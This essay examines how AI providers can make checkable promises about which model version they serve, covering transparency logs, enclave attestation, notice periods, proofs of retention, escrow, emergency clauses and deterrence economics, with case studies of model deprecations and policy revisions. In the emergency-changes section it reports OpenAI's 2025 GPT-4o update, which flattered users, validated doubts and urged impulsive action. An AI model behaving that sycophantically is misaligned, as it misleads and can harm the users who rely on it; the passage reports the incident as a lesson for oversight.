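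The provider breaks the freeze if any reply comes from other files or settings. If the provider's servers produce attestations, the buyer's agent can compare each one with entry 7, and a single mismatch is enough to reveal a breach. To convince a court, the buyer must also show that the server was the provider's, since anyone can rent a machine with the same chip and load a different model on it. The provider should therefore publish a signed list of its enclaves' public keys. If an attestation is signed with an unlisted key, the buyer's agent can refuse it, but the buyer cannot prove that it came from the provider.

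Without attestation, the buyer can only repeat its trials. The results can't show whether the weights or the settings changed, but the buyer doesn't need to know which, because the promise covers both.

A breach could still go undetected if it affected only customers who never check, or if a router rewrote the supplier's instructions before they reached the attested software.

### Notice

> From 1 July, we will use a new version only if its entry has been in the log for at least 30 days. Customers, and the companies they deal with, can test the new version as negotiator-next from the day we log it.

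The buyer's agent can enforce this delay itself. It accepts a version only with an inclusion proof against a tree head that witnesses countersigned at least 30 days ago. If the provider logged the version yesterday, no such proof exists, and the provider would need several dishonest witnesses to backdate one. The agent also checks that the start date in the entry has passed. With a downloadable model, the user's software can apply the same rule before loading a version.

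This arrangement, delayed activation, has a loophole. The provider could log 20 candidates on the same day, wait a month and then pick any of them. Every candidate would be old enough, but the buyer would learn very little from the notice. The promise should therefore allow only one pending version for each model name, and the entry should lapse if the provider does not start using that version within, say, a week of the stated date.

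The right to test the new version matters because a digest doesn't show how the model will behave. With only the digest, the buyer would have 30 days' notice of a change but could do little except look for another supplier. The test server needs attestation too, because otherwise the provider could offer a lenient model for testing and install a tougher one on the day of the update.

### Disclosure of every change

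> We will use only files and settings that are already in the log to answer customers' requests, in trials and in normal service.

The wording mentions trials because providers test updates on real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a promising model to a small number of ChatGPT users before release and compares their reactions with those of other users. If the promise covered only normal service, a provider would not have to log the models it tests this way.

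Outsiders can prove a breach with one attested reply from an unlogged version, but however many replies they check, they can't prove that the provider has logged every version. An auditor or employee inside the company might find an unlogged one.

In January 2026, Elon Musk promised that the social network X would publish the code for the recommendation system behind its "For You" feed and repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). Anyone can check whether a release appears on time, but it is much harder to tell whether the published system is the one in use. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* suggests that the feed probably runs on a specialised model instead of the published one, and that the release seems to leave out the weightings that decide which posts get priority.

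### Limits on the procedure

> We will make version 8 from version 7 by running the code in log entry P on data that meets the rules in that entry. We will use version 8 only if it passes the tests in that entry.

In April version 8 does not exist, so the provider can commit only to a procedure for making it. Nobody, including the provider, can be certain how the resulting model will behave, but the procedure can exclude some causes of change, such as training data written by one large customer. In July the provider has version 8 and can commit to its exact digest. This fixes how the model will behave, and the buyer can test it to find out. The two commitments work well together because the procedure gives the buyer some protection three months before the digest is available.

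Some of the data won't exist in April either. The provider can instead commit to rules about sources, dates and filters, for instance that no customer may supply more than 1% of the examples. It then logs the digest of the actual dataset before training starts. An auditor can read the data, compare it with the rules and rerun parts of the training. A promise to use "high-quality data" excludes nothing, so nobody could show that the provider had broken it.

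The tests need a scoring method and a pass mark, for example that the agent must accept at least 75% of 1,000 valid claims for late delivery. The buyer can add a test without letting the provider train for it. In April, the buyer publishes a hiding commitment to a set of claims, and it reveals the claims only after the provider has logged the digest of version 8. The provider can then check the claims against the commitment to confirm that the buyer did not change them.

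Entry P must also say what happens if version 8 fails. Suppose the procedure produces models that pass only 20% of the time. If the provider can keep trying with new random seeds, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one pass:

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89.

The provider should therefore log each run before it starts, stop after two failures and keep version 7.

Anyone can detect a missing run entry or a failed public test, but usually only the auditor can detect forbidden data. No outsider can check which private experiments led the provider to choose this procedure.

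### Retention

> We will keep the files and serving software in log entry 7 for five years, post a proof on the first day of each month, and run the model for the named auditor within ten working days of a request.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, partly for research and for users who value a particular model. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The 2025 promise does not provide for any outside check that the weights still exist.

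#### Proofs of retrievability

Publishing the model's digest every month would not prove that the provider still has the weights, because it could delete all 2 TB of them and keep the 32-byte digest. A proof of retrievability requires an answer that the provider can compute only if it still has the file. Juels and Kaliski (2013), in *PORs*, begin with a simple version. The file's owner picks a secret key and computes a hash of the key and the file together before giving the file to an archive. Later, the owner reveals the key and asks the archive for the same hash. The archive could not have computed it in advance because it didn't know the key.

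Each check uses up one key and requires the archive to read the whole file. Juels and Kaliski consider this too much work for an archive with many large files, but it seems tolerable for one model checked once a month. Hashing Llama-3.1-405B took about half an hour in the tests described earlier. An auditor could visit the provider once and prepare 60 keys and answers, enough for five years.

Their main scheme reads only a small part of the file at each check:

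1. The owner adds redundant data, so that the file can be recovered even if the archive loses a small part of it.
2. The owner encrypts the result, inserts random blocks called sentinels and shuffles everything. Encrypted data also looks random, so the archive cannot tell which blocks are sentinels.
3. At each check, the owner names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their contents. An archive that has lost much of the file will have lost a similar share of the sentinels.

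In their example, a 2 GB file with a million sentinels grows by about 15%. If the archive has damaged 0.5% of the blocks, a check of 1,000 sentinels detects this with probability at least

1 − (1 − 0.005/4)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 71%.

Dividing by 4 accounts for an archive that still returns damaged blocks correctly up to three-quarters of the time. After 12 checks, the chance of missing the damage is below one in a million.

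The scheme assumes that one party prepares the file and another stores it. A provider that keeps its own weights would do both, so it could save the sentinels and delete everything else. An auditor therefore has to prepare the file and hold the key.

#### A public record of retained models

A check that the provider still has the weights can work without a secret key, so that anyone can verify it. Juels and Kaliski mention a variant in which the verifier keeps only the root of a Merkle tree over the file. The provider could put this root in the log. Each month, a public lottery would pick 1,000 blocks, and the provider would publish them with their inclusion proofs. If 0.5% of the blocks were missing, one check would fail to detect the loss with probability 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.7%. For a 2 TB model split into 4 KB blocks, the blocks and proofs published each month would total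 about 5 MB.

People who want laboratories to preserve retired models have proposed a public record of such proofs, called "proof of retention". Storage would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars a year for each model. The main difficulty is that a provider could register a file full of zeros and keep it for decades, so an auditor has to confirm at the start that the registered file is the model in entry 7. If the provider encrypts the file to keep the weights secret, the auditor must also check periodically that the provider still has the key.

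A provider with attested servers like Tinfoil's could skip part of this work. Its attestations already contain the root of a Merkle tree over the disk image the model runs from. Monthly proofs against the same root would show that the provider still has the image it once used to serve the model. The published blocks would disclose about 4 MB of weights each month, or roughly 0.01% of a 2 TB model over five years.

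Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that an archive can pass every check and then refuse to release the file. The wording above therefore obliges the provider to run the model for an auditor, but nobody can test in advance whether the provider will comply when the result might embarrass it.

### Escrow with a scheduled reveal

Escrow removes this dependence on the provider's cooperation. The provider gives a copy of the weights to a third party, which releases it when a stated condition is met. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposed escrow as part of a scheme for checking what laboratories claim about the safety of their models. Tang's *Safety cases we can check together* has three steps:

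1. The provider includes a digest of each deployed snapshot in the model's ID, and serves the model deterministically so that others can later replay its answers.
2. It runs the safety tests for the model's system card (the document that reports them) inside an enclave, which records complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places the weights in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing them. Anyone can then check the digest and the transcripts.

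Before the reveal, the provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The first two steps would help with the promises above, since a monitor could see a snapshot change and an auditor could check recorded acceptance tests. Unlike the other methods, the reveal would let the buyer check whether the provider had served the promised model all along. If the buyer had saved its conversations with the supplier's agent, it could replay them on the revealed weights. This would work only if the provider also revealed the settings and the supplier disclosed its private instructions. The buyer's six-month agreement would probably have ended long before the reveal.

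The schedule for releasing old weights is hard to write. Tang's example of a suitable time is when public models already "dominate on all tracked risks", so that releasing the old weights would add little danger. Somebody has to judge when that is true, and a provider that wanted to delay could dispute the judgement for years. A fixed date avoids this dispute, but the provider would have to choose it without knowing how dangerous the weights might look by then. A compromise would be to fix a date but let a named reviewer postpone it, with published reasons.

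Escrow creates another copy of the weights that thieves could steal, whereas a proof of retention doesn't require an extra copy. Encrypting the escrowed copy reduces this risk. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, released by the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted, and a separate key broker service sends the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets conditions signed by the model's builder. An escrow agent could use this to let an auditor run an old model without letting the auditor copy it.

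OPAQUE designed the standard to protect builders from their customers, so the builder sets the conditions and can withdraw access later. For escrow, the provider must not be able to do either once the promise is made, so an independent broker would have to hold the key under conditions fixed at the start. The standard is still a developer preview, and its public tests use synthetic evidence instead of real hardware. Like other uses of attestation, it fails if an attacker extracts a key from the chip.

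### The supply agreement day by day

Suppose the provider makes all five promises on 1 April and uses attested servers. Every message from the supplier's agent carries an enclave's signature. The buyer's agent fetches a fresh tree head each morning and checks each message as it arrives. The provider makes one update in August that keeps the promises, then breaks them in September.

| Date | What the provider does | What the buyer's agent sees |
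|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Logs version 7, the freeze and the procedure for version 8 | The first message matches version 7, and trading begins |
| 2 April – 30 June | Serves version 7 and posts a retention proof each month | Every message matches version 7, and the log has no new version |
| 1 July | Ends the freeze | Version 7, as before |
| 2–9 July | Logs the dataset and the training run, then trains with a seed from a public lottery | Version 7 in messages, and entries for the dataset and the run in the log |
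| 10 July | Logs version 8, to start on 9 August | An alert that version 7 has 30 days left |
| 11 July – 8 August | Offers version 8 for testing and admits the auditor | Version 7 in messages, version 8 on the test server, and on 24 July the auditor's approval |
| 9 August | Starts moving customers to version 8 | Messages from either version, and it accepts both |
| 10 August | Completes the move and logs the end of version 7 | Version 8 only, and from now on it refuses version 7 |
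| 11 August – 13 September | Serves version 8 and posts a retention proof for version 7 on 1 September | Every message matches version 8 |
| 14 September | Gives the supplier a tougher, unlogged model | A message with an unknown root. It refuses the message, stops new orders and alerts the buyer |
| 15 September | Logs the tougher model as version 9, with a start date of 14 September | An entry that is in today's tree head but not in yesterday's. It still refuses version 9 |
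| 16–30 September | Returns the supplier to version 8 | Version 8 again, but it places no new orders until the buyer decides whether to continue |

During the test period in July, the buyer repeats its trials. Version 7 had accepted 160 of 200 valid claims, and version 8 accepts 156. The difference of 2 percentage points is well within the ordinary variation of about 4 points, so the buyer carries on. If version 8 had accepted only 120, the provider might still have kept all its promises, depending on the tests in entry P, but the buyer would have had the rest of the 30 days to renegotiate or leave.

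The September change broke two promises. The provider served a version that was not in the log, and it gave no notice. To start serving version 9 on 14 September, the provider had to log it by 15 August, but it did so 31 days late, on 15 September. The buyer's agent saved the attestation and put its digest in a public log on 14 September, so the provider cannot later claim that it logged version 9 before serving it. Given the late entry, version 9 could not properly start before 15 October, when the agreement would be over.

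A more careful provider could have run the tougher model on a server without attestation. The buyer's agent would have refused the unsigned message, but the buyer would have had no proof of a breach, and the supplier could have blamed a fault in its own software. If none of the servers had been attested, the agent would have noticed nothing on 14 September. If the buyer had then repeated its trials and found that acceptance had fallen by 10 points, about two and a half times the ordinary variation, it would have had good reason to be suspicious but little evidence to persuade a court.

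### Emergency changes

A strict notice period can force a provider to keep serving a model that it knows is harmful. OpenAI faced an emergency of this kind in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

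By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025), so for a time two versions were running under one name.

A 30-day rule without exceptions would have prohibited the new prompt on Sunday and the restoration on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, and some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice. Leaving them with a known fault for a month would be hard to defend, because the rule exists to protect users.

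The same rule would have applied to the faulty update, which OpenAI did not announce because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Acceptance tests might not have stopped the update, since the model generally did well on the company's automated tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users noticed the problem within days of the release. With a month's notice and open testing, outsiders might have found it beforehand. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

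Emergency exceptions can make the promise meaningless, because the provider decides what counts as an emergency and can describe almost any change as a safety fix. In the supply agreement, for example, it could justify replacing an agent that accepts most claims with a tougher one by calling the first agent sycophantic. The safety and compliance exception in OpenAI's notice periods is similarly open to interpretation.

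A provider can reduce this risk by limiting what it may do in an emergency, logging each use of the exception and letting someone else review it:

> In an emergency we may, without notice, stop serving negotiator, return to a version that we served in the past 90 days, or change the system prompt and filters for up to 30 days. We will log the change and our reason before it takes effect, and will use this exception at most twice a year. An independent reviewer will publish a finding on each case within 30 days.

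OpenAI could have done everything it did that weekend under this clause, if it had logged each step. The clause never covers new weights, so the provider could not use it to install a model that bargains harder. The provider could add an instruction to reject more claims, but the buyer's agent would see the new settings at once and could stop trading. The 30-day limit matches the notice period, so if the provider logs a permanent fix on the first day of the emergency, that fix can take effect when the temporary one expires. Without the yearly limit, the provider could renew the temporary change every month.

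The log cannot show whether the stated reason was true. The reviewer needs the provider's internal evidence to determine that, and reaches a finding only after the change has affected customers. The clause also fails if every recent version has the same dangerous fault and no filter can contain it. The provider would then have to stop the service until the notice period for new weights had ended.

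Sometimes an outside party imposes the emergency on the provider. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disagreed with the decision but had to disable both models for all customers to comply. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and that the models returned with new safeguards and changes to access.

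The provider could obey such an order without breaking a freeze like the one above, because the freeze lets it leave requests unanswered. Bringing the model back with different safeguards is a change of settings, even if the weights are the same. The provider would have to log the new safeguards before reopening and use one of its two emergency changes for the year to cover the 30-day notice period.

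## Whether a provider has reason to keep the promise

However carefully a provider words its promise, it can still break it. The buyer in the supply agreement therefore has to consider what the provider would gain and lose by doing so. The case for expecting the provider to keep its word has four premises:

1. Somebody would detect a breach.
2. They could show that the provider was responsible and that the breach was not an accident.
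3. Somebody with power over the provider would then impose a cost on it.
4. That cost would be larger than the gain.

### The deterrence condition

In the simplest case, a provider has reason to keep its promise when

p × L > G,

where p is the probability that somebody detects a breach, L is what the provider then loses, and G is what it gains from the breach. Suppose the supplier offers the provider $2 million in extra business for a tougher negotiator, and discovery would cost the provider $20 million in lost customers. The breach pays only if the chance of detection is below 10%.

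This formula assumes that detection always leads to the full loss. If a is the chance that whoever detects the breach can prove who caused it, and s is the chance that somebody then acts, the condition becomes

p × a × s × L > G.

With p = 60%, a = 50% and s = 30%, the expected loss is only $1.8 million. The provider would gain by cheating even though somebody would probably notice.

The threshold at which cheating becomes worthwhile is the same whether a provider cheats once or every month, even though repeated cheating will almost certainly be caught eventually. Suppose the provider gains g each month and has a probability p of being caught each month. On average it can cheat for 1/p months and collect g/p before it is caught and loses L. Cheating is worthwhile if g/p > L, or equivalently g > p × L. Repeated cheating is less worthwhile than cheating once only if the loss grows with the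 length of the deception.

The condition also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An employee who takes a bribe to swap the model keeps the money and bears little of the company's loss, so the threat to the company's reputation is a weak deterrent.

### Whether anyone would notice

Cryptographers usually design protocols either for participants who follow the rules or for attackers who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced a case between the two, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not if discovery is too likely. They think this describes many companies, for which the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would be too damaging.

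Their protocols guarantee that honest participants have at least a probability ε, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat. In the basic version, one participant prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The other opens and checks one at random, and they use the remaining copy. A participant who corrupts one copy therefore has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance is 90%.

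Substituting ε for p shows how much checking a promise needs. The loss must be more than twice the gain when ε is 50%, and more than 1.11 times the gain when ε is 90%. Preparing five times as many copies thus reduces the required loss by less than half. If a provider has a lot to lose, imperfect checks that take little work may be enough.

Aumann and Lindell define ε as the chance of catching an adversary each time it tries to cheat. If an adversary cheats in 1% of runs, even perfect checks will catch it in only 1% of all runs. The chance that matters to a buyer is therefore the chance of detection if the provider cheats on that buyer's agreement, and random audits across all customers barely raise it.

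They also require the protocol itself to report cheating, because honest participants may be unable in practice to spot a difference that exists in principle. The buyer's agent comes close to this when it checks an attestation on every message. Without attestations, p depends on how often the buyer repeats its trials and how much the model has changed. For some breaches, such as deleting old weights when the provider posts no retention proofs, p is close to zero.

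### Telling a breach from an accident

In Aumann and Lindell's protocols, honest participants report cheating only if it happened. Tests of a model's behaviour are less reliable. Suppose customers test 1,000 hosted models, and the providers have secretly changed 10 of them. The test detects 90% of the changed models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 9 changed models and about 50 unchanged ones, so only 15% of the alarms are genuine. Repeating the test on the flagged models raises the share to 77%, but only if the false alarms were due to chance, because a persistent software fault would set off the alarm again.

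False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish honest providers. If f is the probability of a false alarm, an honest provider already expects to lose f × L, so the condition becomes

(p − f) × L > G.

With p = 30%, f = 5% and L = $20 million, the left side is $5 million, still more than the $2 million gain. But if the buyer runs the test monthly for six months, an honest provider has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Its expected loss is over $5 million, so it would do better to promise nothing. If customers instead learn to ignore alarms, a dishonest provider can break its promise and have a real alarm dismissed as false.

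Comparing attested digests avoids chance variation, but a mismatch can still have an accidental cause. If the servers involved in Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault had produced attestations, customers might have seen an unexpected configuration and suspected a deliberate change.

A promise can make the provider responsible for every mismatch, whatever the cause, and set the heaviest penalty for deliberate ones. A provider that promptly reports its own fault might pay a small fee. If it refuses to open its records to the named auditor within ten days, it would pay as much as for a deliberate breach.

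The buyer also has to convince other people. Asharov and Orlandi (2012) point out in *Calling Out Cheaters* that someone who catches a cheat in the basic covert model cannot prove it to a judge. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this rules out such protocols in many practical settings.

Asharov and Orlandi's solution is a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest participant's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent participant. An attestation signed by a server on the provider's published list could serve a similar purpose, as long as nobody has extracted the server's key.

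If buyers can prove a breach publicly, less frequent checking is also enough to deter one. Suppose the provider gains $2 million by breaking the promise. If only the buyer learns of the breach and the provider loses $4 million, the chance of detection, p, must exceed 50% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If the buyer can publish proof and other customers leave, raising the loss to $40 million, p only has to exceed 5%.

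### Who could punish a provider

Valsorda describes transparency as ultimately "reputation staking". The provider's reputation is at stake only if somebody will act on what the log reveals. In Certificate Transparency, browser makers can act by refusing certificates, because a certificate that browsers refuse is of little use to a public website.

Google used this power against Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec at first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google soon found more in the logs and required Symantec to log every new certificate. After further problems emerged in 2017, Google decided to phase out its trust in Symantec's certificates. Chrome rejected the last of them in late 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business.

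In June 2024 Google announced similar action against Entrust, after several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. From that November, Chrome stopped trusting newly issued Entrust certificates by default but continued to accept older ones until they expired. It used timestamps from the logs to tell them apart, so Google could punish Entrust without immediately breaking thousands of websites.

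Nobody has quite the same power over a model provider. Large customers can leave, but they must first test another model and adapt their products to it, whereas a website can often replace its certificate within hours. In the supply agreement, the most influential customer is also the supplier that asked the provider to break its promise.

Cloud platforms and app stores could refuse to offer models whose versions are missing from a public log. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud already set their own retirement dates for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. But platforms earn money from the models they offer, and customers can buy directly from the provider instead.

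A court can award damages, but the buyer has no contract with the provider. The buyer could ask the provider to make the promise to it directly and agree on a sum to pay for each breach. In English and American law, courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm, which limits how large L can be.

Regulators can punish some broken promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework for catastrophic risks faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty alone would not outweigh the supplier's $2 million, even if detection were certain. A company can also leave other promises out of the framework the law covers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that the company has a separate document for complying with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

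Buyers' software agents could come closest to the role of browsers, because they can refuse an unlogged model automatically, without a court or a regulator. One buyer's refusal has little effect on the provider, but if the most widely used purchasing software refused unlogged models by default, the provider could lose much of its market at once. Getting started would be difficult because no major provider appears to keep such a log, so a buyer that insisted on one today would have almost nobody to trade with. Chrome could introduce its rules gradually because it already had a large share of users.

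### When the loss shrinks or the gain grows

A provider has the most to lose from a damaged reputation when it expects many more years of business. If it is about to close, sell the company or leave the market, L may fall sharply just as the buyer needs protection. A deposit helps because the provider cannot recover it by leaving. Suppose a third party holds $10 million and pays it out automatically if the auditor finds a breach, so that s is close to 1. With p = 60% and a = 50%, the expected loss is $3 million, enough to outweigh the supplier's offer even if the provider's reputation is worth nothing.

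The gain from breaking the promise can also grow after the provider makes it. A competitor may release a much better model, making a freeze far more expensive than the provider expected. A deposit that was large enough in April may be too small by June. The buyer can ask for a larger one, but the provider will want something in return for risking more money.

### What providers have done with earlier promises

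A provider breaks a promise by acting against it while it is still in force. It revises the promise openly if it announces new terms before acting on them. Both can hurt people who relied on the original promise, but nobody has to detect an open revision.

#### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that users got no notice period. If they reopened an old conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the closest GPT-5 model, which had different weights. OpenAI does not seem to have broken a promise, because its published notice periods applied to the API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

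Many users objected, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. He said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. On 12 August he added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the head of ChatGPT called the abrupt removal an oversight.

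On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes free users, it understates demand among the paying users for whom Altman had restored the model. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

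Nobody can prove that OpenAI broke its promise of "plenty" of notice, because Altman never gave a number. But fifteen days is short compared with the six months that OpenAI promises API customers for generally available models. It is also half the notice OpenAI gave in March 2026 for removing GPT-5 Thinking mini from ChatGPT's options, according to its *Model release notes*.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement about the API also left the company free to change its plans. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* quoted a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI did "not currently plan" to retire older models there and would give advance notice if that changed. OpenAI has since announced API retirements, but with notice, as it said it would.

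The August 2025 protests over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o show that ordinary users can make a provider reverse a decision within a day. But those users could see at once that the model was gone. If OpenAI had changed the weights and kept the name, they would have had much less evidence and probably less success.

#### Retirement schedules and preserved weights

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its published history suggests it has kept this promise. The 11 announcements between September 2024 and November 2026 gave between 60 and 189 days' notice. The company also gives each active model an earliest retirement date, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5, but labels these dates tentative.

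| Model and service | Announced | Withdrawal date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after its return | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5 snapshot in OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| Claude Haiku 3 in Anthropic's API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 3 in Anthropic's API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |

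Anthropic has edited its page of past model retirements since the original announcements. The entry for September 2024, for example, recommends a replacement model from October 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the dates, and it emails API customers who are using a model before retiring it. Still, a public log could prove what the company said at the time, which the page alone cannot do.

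The promise to preserve weights should be easy to keep. Anthropic calls it a "small and low-cost first step". Since G is so small, even a slight risk of discovery gives the company reason not to delete any weights. But the promise offers no protection if Anthropic closes.

Keeping old models available is much more expensive, and Anthropic has made a much weaker promise about it. It still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API, but says it is not committing to do the same for every model.

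#### The dropped pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

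The pledge had an escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer was close to passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change, including ambiguous test results, slow government action and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. It said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. If so, Anthropic openly revised the pledge rather than breaking it.

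Some people who had relied on the pledge disagreed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected major changes, though he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

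The critics are right that a company restricts itself very little if it may rewrite its pledge at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July.

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since Anthropic makes that judgement itself, outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach.

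Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical of the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer openness about limits to a pledge the company would not keep. They also warn that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

For the buyer in the supply agreement, a provider that openly changes its promise may be a greater risk than one that secretly breaks it. A provider that can legitimately withdraw its freeze in May has no need to cheat. The freeze should therefore include a sentence such as "We will not change or withdraw this promise before 1 July." Any change to the 30-day notice rule should also require at least 30 days' notice.

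### Changes approved in advance by law

The makers of AI-based medical devices have a legal incentive to describe their updates in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

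Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after the provider puts them on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The US rule requires the FDA to approve the plan, whereas under the Act the provider does the assessment itself for many kinds of high-risk system, so an outsider may never have reviewed the planned changes.

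Both rules resemble the promise to make new weights by a stated procedure, but under them a company that stays within its plan also avoids another assessment. The provider of the supplier's agent needs nobody's permission to update its model, so it gains no such advantage by logging a procedure. Its customers would have to provide an incentive, perhaps by paying more for a model with a binding promise.

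### The cost of lost flexibility

A provider that binds itself may have to delay improvements as well as harmful changes. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword", since a company may be bound to a burdensome measure that does little to reduce risk. He also argues that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level, because doing so would trigger requirements it might be unable to meet. A provider under a strict freeze could be similarly tempted to call a serious fault harmless to avoid stopping the service or using up an emergency exception.

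Short, renewable promises limit the cost of delaying improvements. If an improvement is equally likely to be ready on any day of a freeze, it will wait for half the freeze on average, which is about six weeks for a three-month freeze and six months for a one-year freeze. If each month of delay costs customers $100,000, the average cost is $150,000 for the shorter freeze and $600,000 for the longer one.

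The provider can also offer the improved model under a new name and keep the frozen one running for customers who want it. Nobody has to wait then, but the provider has to pay for the extra capacity. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

A short promise is also less tempting to break, because the provider can wait for it to end. Suppose the supplier's $2 million offer is spread evenly over six months. If the freeze has six weeks left and the provider has already given notice of the new model, breaking the freeze would gain it only six weeks of the offer, worth about $500,000. With a possible loss of $20 million, a detection probability above 2.5% is enough to deter it, compared with 10% for the full offer.

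A three-month freeze covers only half of the buyer's six-month supply agreement, and the provider may not renew the freeze. The provider could announce by 1 June whether it will extend the freeze beyond 30 June, which would give the buyer a month to prepare. The buyer could also negotiate a right to end the supply agreement if the provider doesn't renew.
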